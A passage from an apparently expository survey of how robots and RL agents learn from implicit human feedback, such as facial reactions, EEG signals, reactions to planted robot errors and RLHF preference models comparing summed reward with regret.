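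The model that learned from these recordings received the face but not the taxi's situation or action. Cui and colleagues left those out so that they could use the same model for other tasks. Leaving them out also makes sense because a model that received them might learn that a parked car means −5 and ignore the face. The drawback is that the model has to interpret a smile the same way whatever has just happened.

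### What six researchers could read from the faces

Before relying on a model, the six authors tried the task themselves. Each watched one shortened session from every participant, showing the participant's face next to a version of the game where plain colors hid what the objects were. They then ranked the three colors by reward.

They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. The authors' mean scores were 0.569, 0.294, 0.255, 0.216, 0.098 and −0.176, which average 0.209. With three objects to rank, that average means they put about 60 percent of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only the highest-scoring author did significantly better than chance after correction for six tests (p = 0.004, against a threshold of 0.0083). That author ordered about 78 percent of the pairs correctly,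 so the faces contained usable information, but most of the authors could not reliably extract it.

Two authors also marked every smile, pout, frown, raised eyebrow, nod, head shake and eye-roll in the videos without seeing the game. Frowns tended to go with losses and nods with gains. Smiles were common but had no strong connection with either, although several earlier systems had treated a smile as praise. Reactions to losing $1 and $5 looked much alike, so a single gesture was a better sign of whether an event was bad than of how bad it was.

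### From one face to a ranking

The model used existing software to measure facial muscle movements and head motion in the video. A neural network then converted these measurements into probabilities that the event had been worth +6, −1 or −5. Three objects can have six possible reward rankings, and the probability of each ranking follows from

P(*m* | *q*, *x*) ∝ P(*q* | *x*, *m*) × P(*m*)

Here *m* is a ranking, *x* is the reaction and *q* is the reward event. Suppose the taxi reaches a blue object and, from the face, the network gives +6 a probability of 50 percent and −1 a probability of 30 percent. This multiplies the odds of rankings in which blue is worth +6, relative to those in which it is worth −1, by 5/3. Ten such reactions multiply the odds by about 165, so even a network that is poor at reading faces can yield a confident estimate over a session.

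Multiplying the probabilities this way treats every reaction as separate evidence. If someone smiles throughout the session because the taxi is funny, the same misleading evidence counts ten times. The model must also be given the times when the taxi reaches something, because it was trained only on events with a reward and cannot detect when an event happens.

Cui and colleagues tested the model in three ways.

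| Test | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking rewards in new taxi sessions | The same 17 | Better than guessing (p = 0.0024) |
| Teaching a taxi live | 10 new people | 9 taxis earned more than a random policy; 7 ended up favoring a ranking that led to the best behavior |
| Ranking a robot arm's attempts to sort cans | 14 of the 17 | τ = 0.70 between average reactions and rewards (p = 0.034) |

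The researchers held back one taxi session from each person, and the results on those sessions are fairly good evidence that the model could interpret the faces of people whose other sessions it had been trained on. Training included a side task of predicting the marked gestures, and without that task the result was weaker but still significant (p = 0.0207). On the sessions that the researchers had judged themselves, the model mostly did badly with the same participants they had found hard to read, which may be because some people show little on their faces.

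Only the live test used people who were not in the model's training data. The pandemic had made laboratory sessions difficult, so Cui and colleagues recruited friends and ran the test at home, without payment or a practice drive. Two of the six possible rankings put passengers first, so about a third of the taxis would have favored passengers by chance. Seven of the ten did, which is encouraging, but only three of them with much confidence. The researchers suspect that paying people would have improved the results, but friends who want the experiment to work may react more helpfully than strangers.

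In the can-sorting test, a real robot arm repeated eight recorded movements. Participants earned $2 when it put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else. The model scored how positive each face looked over the whole movement, and the researchers averaged these scores across people. The correlation of 0.70 is high, but it is based on eight movements and the combined reactions of as many as 14 people, whereas a robot in someone's kitchen would usually see only one person's face.

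### Which event a face belongs to

A participant who sees the taxi heading for a parked car may wince before, during or after the crash. In the marked videos, gestures clustered between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Frowns and nods most often began about 1.5 seconds after the event.

To handle this, the model uses a window of video around each event. The researchers tried windows of different lengths within the range of the gestures and kept the one that predicted rewards best. That window started at the event and lasted at most about 3.6 seconds, so the model could interpret a reaction only after that delay.

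This window leaves out most anticipation. That may be sensible, because the taxi sometimes changed its plan after people had begun to wince, and an earlier start would have included more reactions to the previous event. But the researchers chose the window together with several other settings, using a small set of recordings, so the choice is weak evidence that anticipation is uninformative. The measurements of head motion also drew on the preceding 50 frames, so a head shake just before a crash could still have affected the result.

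A window that looks only forward doesn't separate events that happen close together. If the taxi hits a roadblock and picks up a passenger two seconds later, the window for the roadblock will also include the participant's pleasure at the pickup. Cui and colleagues had a worse version of this problem when they tried to predict each step's advantage and other measures of how good the step was. None of these models did better than always predicting the average. Two consecutive steps have almost the same video but can have quite different advantages, so a model has little to learn from, and so the failure isn't evidence for or against MacGlashan and colleagues' theory that people's feedback follows the advantage.

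### Telling people to use their faces

Experimenters can avoid some of this difficulty by asking people to teach with their expressions. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, compared people who were asked to do this with people who were not. They recruited visitors aged 6 to 72 at a science museum in Amsterdam and analyzed data from 498 of them. Everyone trained a character in a version of the video game Super Mario by pressing one key for good behavior and another for bad. The researchers also told some people that the character would learn from their faces, although it learned only from the keys. Some saw a leaderboard comparing their character's score with those of family or friends training in the same room.

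Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict which key a person had pressed, using two seconds of video centered on each key press. They tested it only on people who were not in its training data. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

| Group | "Good" presses recognized | "Bad" presses recognized | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Told to use their faces | 65% | 73% | 70% |
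| Leaderboard | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 75% | 78% |

People who were told that their facial expressions mattered moved their mouths more, which Li and colleagues attributed to exaggeration. The leaderboard helped the network at least as much as this instruction did, mainly by making approval easier to recognize. Giving people a stake in the score, as the taxi's payments did, may therefore make their faces more informative without asking anyone to act out a reaction. But competing with relatives is different from being paid, and some people may have smiled because they were beating a family member.

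These percentages are of little use for comparing the museum study with the taxi study, because their labels have different sources. Li and colleagues checked faces against the person's own verdict, while the taxi study took its labels from the taxi's score. A key press also marks the moment of judgment, which removes most of the timing problem. And all the museum visitors were deliberately teaching, so even the group given no instruction about faces was not reacting as spectators would.

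Li and colleagues tested the network on recorded sessions rather than live, replaying them to a new learner with each key press replaced by the network's guess. In three of the groups, this worked only slightly better than random feedback. In the group with both the leaderboard and the instruction, the learner reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when it received the correct key every time. Finishing one level earns 100, so neither learner played well. Part of the loss came from reducing feedback to good or bad, because learners that received the original, weighted key presses could recover from setbacks that the others could not.

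### Brain responses to scripted mistakes

Brain signals are much harder to pose than smiles. When people notice a mistake, the voltage at their scalp changes in a characteristic way, called an error-related potential. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) recorded it with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the head. Twelve people watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one move toward a target, and silently judged each move. The script made 20 percent of the moves go the wrong way. The difference between the signals for wrong and correct moves had a positive peak after about 300 milliseconds and a negative one after about 500.

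The cursor moved every 1.7 to 3 seconds, so a response that peaks within half a second of a move clearly belongs to that move. It is rarely as clear which move caused a frown.

After about 350 scripted moves per person, Iturrate and colleagues let the devices learn from the decoded signals. The decoder classified individual moves correctly 72.5 to 74.3 percent of the time, depending on the device. On the targets used for training, the devices reached an average of more than 12 targets in 100 moves, versus about 2.3 when moving at random. The two arms also learned to reach new targets without retraining of the decoder.

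Two simpler explanations could undermine this result. The decoder might have detected the direction of a move, perhaps through the viewer's eye movements, much as the person with a side habit pressed "good" for left turns. Iturrate and colleagues found that it could not distinguish directions among moves with the same label. The signal might also reflect surprise, since wrong moves in the script were rare. But the learning devices began by moving at random, when mistakes were common, and the decoder was about as accurate then as it was later, so rarity is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

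A script's error rate needs careful planning for the same reason. *Brain computer interface to distinguish between self and other related errors* describes a script that had an error probability of 25 to 35 percent but never made two errors in a row. The actual rate was 23.3 percent, and an attentive participant could have worked out that the move after a mistake was always correct.

Reading brain signals is worth the trouble only if it works better than asking people. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), online workers pressed keys to judge an agent that made the correct move in a maze 80 percent of the time. They caught 53.4 percent of the wrong moves when moves were 1.5 seconds apart, but only 21.6 percent when they were half a second apart, even after the researchers removed workers who had judged fewer than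 half the moves. EEG did better, but the signals came from five volunteers in a laboratory, who were probably paying more attention than anonymous workers online.

Newer methods still have to be calibrated to each person. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) measured blood flow in the front of the brain, a signal that lags by five to seven seconds. Twenty-five people watched or controlled agents in three tasks. In the watching sessions, the agent behaved well until a recorded point of failure and badly for the rest of the attempt. This pattern suits a slow signal better than isolated mistakes would.

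Santaniello and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of failures a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are right. For people whose data had helped train the classifier, the average was 0.67, where chance was 0.50. For new people it ranged from 0.44 to 0.54, and adding a fifth of the new person's own data raised it to between 0.52 and 0.57. The 0.67 may be somewhat too high because the classifier worked on overlapping stretches of signal. If neighboring stretches were split between training and testing, some of the test data had also been used in training.

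*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used decoded EEG as part of the reward for a simulated arm that had to move a can past obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of attempts, compared with 54 percent for an arm with a detailed hand-written reward and none for an arm rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions. But the EEG came from older recordings of 12 people watching a different robot. The result shows that a learner can tolerate an unreliable decoder, but not whether people's brains would respond usefully to this arm.

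### Asking people what they thought as well

When participants are paid by the agent's score, the experimenter knows which events should please them, but not which ones did. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides two sets of recordings that pair people's faces with their own ratings of a robot. Researchers can use them to check whether someone who frowned at an action also disliked it.

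In one set, 72 people played six games of Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot called Nao and pressed keys to give it feedback. They believed they were teaching it to be a better teammate, but its strategy depended on which of the six games they were playing. In the first two games, it never crossed to the person's side to help. It crossed three times in each of the next two games and once at the end of each of the last two. In the other set, 40 people rated the actions of a robot photographer that told jokes, gave instructions and changed its pose.

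Faces became less expressive over time. During Nao's visits in the last two games, participants showed less facial movement than in the middle two. The robot's behavior had also changed, because it now came only after clearing its own side, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. Expressions also faded between its first visit in the third game and its third visit in the fourth, which is a better comparison because the robot was following the same strategy both times. With the photographer, the decline was slight, and people became more expressive during the four actions leading up to each photograph.

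Candon and colleagues conclude that models should take the history of an interaction into account. A model like the taxi's, which uses only a few seconds of video at a time, could mistake a bored participant's faint frown for indifference. Asking for ratings may also change people's facial expressions, because people who press keys to teach a robot are no longer just watching it.

In an earlier online study, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded 194 people during a multiplayer game without collecting ratings during play. They compared the players' nonverbal signals with survey answers about which agent behavior the players preferred, and the signals appeared to help predict the answers. Other researchers use similar reactions more narrowly, to detect that a robot has failed.

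In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon recalls first wanting to study learning from implicit feedback alone, partly because of a lab mate's work on EMPATHIC. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), participants assemble pizzas with a robot that instead learns their preferences from both the buttons they press and what they do as they work together.

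## Planted mistakes in conversation and in a public hallway

The taxi study used a model to estimate from a face how much an event was worth. To detect its own mistakes, a robot needs only a sign that something has gone wrong. Two experiments with planted errors seem to conflict on whether people give such a sign. In a university hallway, people reacted to nearly every mistake a coffee robot made. In a laboratory, neither software nor human observers could tell from people's faces when a talking robot had made a mistake.

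### Coffee without an experimenter

In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm that made coffee in a university building for six hours a day over about three weeks. Visitors ordered on a touch screen, paid on the honor system and watched the arm work, with no experimenter standing by.

The software planted four kinds of error at random, at most one per coffee. The arm failed to pick up the finished cup, left out the coffee capsule, left out the cup or didn't press the button. It then corrected itself, so people got the drink they had paid for. The arm also made unplanned mistakes.

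The recordings cover 39 visits by 49 people, 26 by people alone and 13 by groups of two to seven. They contain 43 errors, spread over 25 of the visits. Two coders found a reaction to 42 of the errors. For 25 of the 43 errors, someone also described what had gone wrong or guessed at the cause.

The coders also noted what people did when there was no error. The table shows how often each reaction occurred during errors, as a share of the 43 errors, and outside them, as a share of the 39 visits.

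| Reaction | Share of errors | Share of visits, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to the robot | 14% | 10% |
| Talking to oneself | 7% | 8% |
| Talking to the group | 51% | 33% |
| Talking to a passerby | 7% | 15% |
| Talking, total | 49% | 54% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Other sounds without words | 42% | 28% |
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
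| Gesturing with hands | 30% | 38% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Walking around | 14% | 10% |
| Walking away | 7% | 10% |
| Shaking head | 9% | 3% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Recording the robot | 7% | 44% |
| Using a phone | 5% | 38% |

(The total for talking can't be lower than the figure for talking to the group, so one of the two must be slightly off.)

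People laughed at 15 of the 43 errors (35 percent) and laughed outside errors in 13 visits (33 percent). Laughter may still be a useful sign of a mistake, because the first percentage is a share of errors and the second is a share of visits, which gave people far more time to laugh. A first reaction to an error lasted 9.5 seconds on average, while a visit lasted almost five and a half minutes. In total, first reactions took up about seven minutes, and the rest of the visits took up 204 minutes.

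A robot that detects a laugh needs the share of all laughs that follow errors. That share can't be calculated from the table, which counts a visit once however often people laughed. If people laughed once in each of those 13 visits, 15 of 28 laughs, or 54 percent, would follow errors. If they laughed five times in each, the share would fall to 19 percent.

Grimacing, freezing and stepping in to help look like better signs of an error, since the coders saw them only after errors. But even helping, the most common of the three, followed fewer than half of the errors. The coders also knew when the errors had happened, which may have influenced what they counted as a grimace.

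Coders' knowledge of the errors may also have raised the 97.67 percent figure. Reactions began on average 18.8 seconds after people could first have noticed the error, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds, so some came very late. When people are already smiling, talking and leaning in, a coder who knows about an error can usually find something that looks like a response to it.

### Companions, return visits and errors nobody planned

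Almost all of the informative speech came from groups. The published percentages imply that someone offered information about 22 of the 23 errors in front of a group, but only 3 of the 20 in front of a lone visitor, who had nobody to explain them to. Groups said 2.81 informative sentences a minute, compared with 0.20 for lone visitors. The rate of irrelevant sentences differed even more, at 4.18 a minute for groups and 0.10 for lone visitors, so a microphone near a group picks up more speech about the robot but also much more unrelated speech.

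Seven people came back for more coffee. Five of them stopped filming the robot, and three paid it less attention. Three also reacted when the robot got something right that it had got wrong before. One said "oh it worked this time", and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. A program that treated every reaction as a sign of an error would have counted these successes as new errors.

Thirteen visits included more than one error. In nine of them people stepped in to help, in six they looked at their phones, read the consent forms or walked away, and in seven they spoke more negatively about the robot.

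Stiber and colleagues don't give separate reaction rates for planted and unplanned errors, but at most one error of either kind went without a reaction. The bigger difference was that the robot repaired the planted errors itself, while 22 errors, many of them unplanned, went uncorrected at first and could cause further trouble. In one visit the arm dropped a capsule, went through the motions of loading it and brewed plain hot water.

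People reacted again to the consequences of 14 of these 22 errors, and in nine cases the later reactions were more explicit. The visitor who saw the capsule fall first said "Oh no" and later explained that the machine wouldn't brew without one. A script that repairs every mistake promptly may therefore prevent the clearest reactions.

### A robot that explained recipes

In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), 40 people each held six conversations with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. It explained recipes and asked questions along the way. Participants believed they were trying six different systems, but every conversation followed a script in which the robot interrupted, said too much, said too little or made irrelevant comments. It tried to repair some of these mistakes by apologizing, explaining or promising to do better.

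After replying to each thing the robot said, participants pressed a button to report whether it had been a mistake or out of place. Their answers were the labels, so a planted error that a participant didn't mind did not count as a mistake. Participants marked 27.2 percent of the 2,600 exchanges as mistaken or out of place.

Janssens and colleagues then trained neural networks to predict the verdicts from silent video of people's faces. Software picked the three moments with the most facial movement in each exchange, and the networks received a second of video around each. The researchers scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen mistake a higher score than a randomly chosen exchange without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best network reached 0.48.

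A check of the method on 139 short online clips of obviously confused or neutral faces gave an AUC of 0.78. The accuracy of 69.7 percent was no better than answering "confused" every time, because 70 percent of the clips showed confusion. The AUC is better evidence that the method can recognize an expressive face, although the test set had only about 28 clips.

Seventeen people unfamiliar with the study also watched 20 of the exchanges without sound. They saw each exchange in full, so the software's choice of moments could not have lowered their accuracy. They correctly identified 50 percent of the exchanges with a mistake and 59 percent of those without one, or 56 percent overall. Always answering "no mistake" would have scored 70 percent, and the best rater only matched that. The raters agreed with one another no more than chance would predict.

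Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it in a way that even another person can see. They acknowledge that the experiment may have discouraged expression. Participants probably expected mistakes, which had no consequences for them, and the robot didn't respond to their faces. Participants also had a button for reporting mistakes, and someone who is about to report a mistake has less reason to frown at it. Taking the button away from half the participants, and using the script to label their exchanges, would test whether the button reduced expression.

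### From reaction back to error

The 97.67 percent is the probability of a reaction given an error. A robot that sees a reaction needs the reverse, the probability of an error given a reaction. By Bayes' rule, this is

P(error | reaction) = P(reaction | error) × P(error) / [P(reaction | error) × P(error) + P(reaction | no error) × P(no error)]

The answer therefore also depends on how often people react when nothing is wrong and how often the robot makes an error (the base rate).

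Suppose a robot makes 1,000 movements, 50 of them wrong. People react to 98 percent of the wrong ones, but they also smile, talk or lean in after 30 percent of the correct ones. They grimace after 20 percent of the wrong movements and 0.5 percent of the correct ones.

| Signal | After wrong movements | After correct movements | Chance that the signal marks an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reaction | 49 | 285 | 15% |
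| Grimace | 10 | about 5 | 68% |

If the robot stopped at every reaction, it would catch nearly all of its errors but stop needlessly 285 times. If it stopped only at a grimace, it would usually be right to stop but would miss 40 of the 50 errors. The absence of a reaction is more informative, because only one of the 666 movements that drew none was wrong.

Planting many errors makes reactions look more reliable. If half of the 1,000 movements were wrong and people behaved as before, 77 percent of reactions would correspond to an error instead of 15 percent.

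The base rate alone can't explain the recipe result, because neither the AUC nor the raters' accuracy on each kind of exchange depends on how common mistakes are. The raters answered "mistake" for 50 percent of the mistakes and 41 percent of the other exchanges. In a sample where 30 percent of exchanges were mistakes, an exchange they labeled a mistake had only about a 34 percent chance of being one. The raters could tell very little from people's faces in either case.

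The hallway study doesn't show how well reactions separate errors from correct movements, since it has no matching count of reactions to correct movements. Its coders could also hear the recordings, and its visitors had companions, a visible mechanical task and a drink at stake. Any of these could make reactions clearer. A fairer comparison would cut the hallway recordings into short clips with and without errors, hide the robot and ask new raters to sort the clips, much as Cui and colleagues did in their taxi study.

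### Rare errors and common ones

False alarms build up quickly in recordings of ordinary use. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) released data from 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both running on large language models. None of the errors were planted. Coders marked 414 moments when the system departed from its intended behavior and 224 when a user interrupted to correct it. They also noted that users did not react to every error.

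Only 11.35 percent of the three-second stretches that the organizers used for training contained one of the 414 errors. Their detector, which used faces, head movements and speech, caught 39.54 percent of the errors in the test recordings and raised 163 false alarms. Its F1 score of 0.24 implies that about 34 of its alarms, or roughly 17 percent, were correct. Users' corrections were rarer, occurring in 3.33 percent of stretches, and only about 8 percent of the alarms for them were correct.

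A test with too many errors misleads in the other direction. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) used webcam recordings of 45 people watching 40 videos of failures by robots or humans and six videos without a failure. The organizers' detector had an F1 score of 0.892 for failures, but answering "failure" every time would have scored 0.93. The detector's success rates on the two kinds of video average 50.4 percent, about the same as guessing. Three teams later beat the organizers' detectors on at least one of the challenge's tasks.

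### Different errors, different reactions

People can react much faster to physical errors than they did to the errors in the hallway. In Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, 23 people thought they had taught a robot arm to unpack pasta, and the arm then dropped a box, as the researchers had planned. Everyone reported seeing the error, but two people showed no visible reaction, and another two also reacted whenever the arm picked something up. On average, reactions began half a second after the error became clear, perhaps because people alone in a laboratory had little else to watch.

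A program that tracked facial muscles detected every drop but raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. The trials lasted a little over a minute, so at that rate, if a robot made one mistake every ten minutes, the program would raise about five false alarms for each real one.

Worse failures also brought faster and more expressive reactions in earlier research cited by Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*. In their own experiment, 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that froze for 15 seconds, misplaced a piece or failed to grip one. A series of different failures lowered people's opinion of the robot's intelligence more than the same failure repeated. The experiment measured opinions instead of reactions, but the result suggests that the response to a failure depends partly on the failures before it.

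The hospital cart in *RFM-HRI* failed in four ways, and participants named their main emotion in each trial. Confusion was the most common response when the cart gave an incomplete instruction or indicated the wrong drawer, while delays more often caused frustration. Confusion became less common over the session as frustration grew. A program that detected only confused faces would therefore do worse on delays and later errors.

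People named surprise in 31 percent of successful trials and only 5 percent of failed ones, so it was not a reliable sign of error. The script made the cart fail in about four trials out of five, which made success the unusual event. The coffee robot's returning visitors may have reacted to success for a similar reason.

People also differ in how they react to failures. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people watching videos with and without failures. Models trained on other people's data classified 60.6 percent of a person's data correctly from webcam footage and 65.8 percent from a camera worn around the neck. Always answering "no failure" would have scored about 58 percent. Training on 5 percent of the person's own data raised the models' scores to 78.8 and 84.7 percent.

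The result is weaker evidence than it seems for calibrating to each person, as Austermann and Yamada did with AIBO. The 5 percent was a random sample from the same recordings as the test data, so a model could have learned how someone happened to look during each video without learning how they respond to failure.

### Asking before acting

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that pauses when a person's face or remark suggests an error and asks something like whether everything is going to plan. It does this only if it is moving or has moved within the last three seconds. If the person answers no, the arm apologizes and carries out a programmed repair. People can also report an error at any time.

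Twenty-eight people used the arm to build a bench and pack boxes, with two planted errors in each task. Half used the version that could ask them questions, and the other half used one that relied on their reports.

| | Bench | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, robot can ask | 9.0 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Average delay, reports only | 11.2 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| Share of errors first caught from reactions, robot can ask | 38.5% | 53.8% |

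The robot that could ask learned of every error, but people had to report about half of them themselves. They made these reports sooner than people using the other version. Stiber and colleagues think the robot's questions encouraged people to report errors sooner. Selection could produce the same pattern, because when the robot detects a reaction before a slow person reports the error, that report is never made, and the average includes only the quicker ones.

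It makes sense for the robot to respond to an unreliable signal with a question, because a needless question takes only a few seconds, while a needless repair may undo correct work. The robot also becomes temporarily less sensitive to faces when someone tells it that nothing is wrong. The evaluation measured delays and the share of errors caught, but not how often the robot asked needlessly. The three-second limit might also work poorly in a hallway, where people took almost 19 seconds on average to react.

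One participant hadn't planned to report an error because they doubted the robot could fix it, but they did report it when the robot asked. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had done something wrong. Both had noticed a mistake and had a reason to keep quiet about it, which fits Janssens and colleagues' explanation for the unreadable faces in their recordings.

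## Choosing between two recorded paths when the reward is known

The robot arm that asked whether everything was going to plan needed only a yes or a no. In RLHF, people often have to choose between two recordings of an agent's behavior. The usual feedback model for these choices assumes that people add up the rewards along each path and tend to prefer the higher total:

P(first path preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))

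Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the summed rewards of the two paths. If they are equal, each path has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A path whose total is one point higher has a 73 percent chance, and one whose total is three points higher has a 95 percent chance.

Ordinary RLHF data can't show whether people choose between paths based on summed reward, because nobody knows the reward function in their heads. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore taught people the rewards of a simple game before asking them to compare paths. The researchers could then calculate the summed-reward model's prediction for every pair and test it against a rival model.

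### Equal totals, different positions

In the game, a delivery van drives around a grid. An ordinary move subtracts 1 point and a move onto brick subtracts 2. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, which adds 50 points, or hits a sheep, which subtracts 50.

The rival model uses regret, which measures how far a path falls short of the best achievable result:

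regret = *V**(start) − [*R* + *V**(end)]

*V** is the highest total reward the van could still earn from a given position, and *R* is the path's total reward. Regret is closely related to the advantage, but it compares the van's moves with the best possible policy instead of the van's usual one.

Suppose the van is five ordinary moves from its destination. The best it can do is make four moves at −1 each and then collect 50, for a total of 46. One path takes it three squares closer, and the other three squares farther away.

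| | Toward the destination | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −3 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 2 | 8 |
| Best achievable from there | 49 | 43 |
| Best final total | 46 | 40 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |

The summed-reward model gives each path a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The regret model puts the difference in regret into the same logistic formula and gives the path toward the destination a 99.8 percent chance. In practice, researchers multiply the rewards by a scale factor fitted to the data, which allows for noisier choices.

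The models can also favor opposite paths. Suppose one car is speeding toward a wall but hasn't lost any reward yet, and another has lost a little by scraping something as it escaped a crash. Summed reward favors the first car, and the other model favors the second. The models agree if both paths start in the same place, involve no chance and run to the end of the task, because nothing then remains to be gained or lost.

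### Choosing the pairs and the people

Online participants learned the rules by driving the van around practice maps. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short animated paths. They could choose either path, call them the same or answer "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

Knox and colleagues listed every possible three-move path on the map, rather than taking paths from a learning agent, and combined them into nearly 30 million pairs. They sampled pairs based on how the two paths differed in summed reward and in the value of the van's position, and deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagreed. This sampling makes the models easier to tell apart, but the overall success rates don't measure how well either model would predict choices between randomly picked paths.

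Later, they added pairs in which only one path ended the game, or in which the paths ended at different times. They did this only to help the summed-reward model, which had learned badly from the original 1,437 choices. Because the addition favored the model they were arguing against, it is less of a concern than adding data after seeing the results would normally be.

The researchers started with 143 people. They removed 58 for doing poorly on a quiz about the game and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a path that hit a sheep over one that did not. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices. The second rule removed 41 percent of the people who had passed the quiz, and it makes both models look better because both predict that people will avoid the sheep. Some of the people it removed were presumably careless, but a company collecting preferences would have careless people too, and it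 would have a harder time finding them without a known reward.

### Which model predicted the choices

Knox and colleagues scored each model by its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the choices people made. The right-hand column shows the loss converted back into a probability, which is the geometric average of those probabilities.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
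|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Adjustable mixture | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. This is partly because no model can score better than guessing on answers of "same".

The adjustable mixture could weight the three parts of regret separately. With the weight on summed reward set to 1, the weight on the end position was 0.94 and the weight on the starting position was −0.53. Pure regret would make these 1 and −1, and pure summed reward would make them both 0. People therefore cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the points it collected, but they made only about half the allowance for its starting position that regret would. Someone comparing two vans may simply prefer the one that is now better off, even if it had a head start.

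The value of the positions also mattered when the researchers held the difference in summed reward constant (correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). This is stronger evidence than the modest difference in loss that summed reward alone doesn't explain the choices.

### The reward functions they recovered

The researchers next used each model to learn the game's rewards from people's choices, and worked out the best policy for the learned rewards. They scored this policy under the true rewards, with 0 for random driving and 1 for perfect driving. The policy scored 0.999 when the regret model learned the rewards from the original 1,437 choices, and −12.7 when the summed-reward model learned them from the same choices.

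An ambiguity explains most of this failure. Suppose we add 2 points to the reward for every move. Every three-move path gains 6 points, so the differences between paths stay the same, and the summed-reward model predicts the same choices. But an ordinary move now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, so the best plan is to drive around forever. However many equal-length paths people compare, their choices can't distinguish the two games under this model. The regret model predicts different choices for the two games because the change alters which moves are best.

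The added pairs removed the ambiguity because the change adds only 2 points to a path that ends after one move but 6 to a three-move path. With these pairs, both models always led to near-optimal driving when given about 180 choices or more. With roughly 20 to 90 choices, the regret model succeeded more often. The regret model's advantage in practice therefore depends heavily on which pairs people compare and how many.

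Chance creates another ambiguity. Suppose a gamble loses 10 points half the time and otherwise wins either 9 or 11, depending on the game. It is worth taking only in the game where it wins 11. But a person who always chooses the higher total will prefer winning to not playing and not playing to losing in both games, so their choices can't be used to tell which game they are playing. A person who chooses based on regret will prefer the better decision whatever its outcome. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

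*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) offers an explanation for why RLHF has worked so well with the summed-reward model. If people choose by regret and the software assumes summed reward, it learns approximate advantages under the best policy instead of rewards. These are zero for the best moves and negative for the others, so an agent that treats them as rewards can still learn to behave well. As with COACH, good results are therefore only weak evidence that the feedback model was right.

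The regret model is also harder to use because it requires the best policy for every reward function the software evaluates. In the van game, the researchers approximated these policies with a set of ready-made ones, but finding a suitable set for a complicated task could be difficult.

### Changing the people instead of the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit a preference model, rather than looking for a model that describes how people already choose.

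In the first experiment, one group (39 people) saw the summed reward beside each path, another (43) saw the regret, labeled "opportunity cost", and a control group (42) saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers.

The second experiment trained people to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score". The biggest possible final score ranks paths from the same start the same way regret does. People practiced on 18 pairs, mostly with feedback. A follow-up trained people on the van game, then had them judge paths in a new spaceship game. Each group in these experiments had ten people.

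The last method changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage choices based on summed reward. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage choices based on regret. Each group had nine people.

The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

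| Method | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

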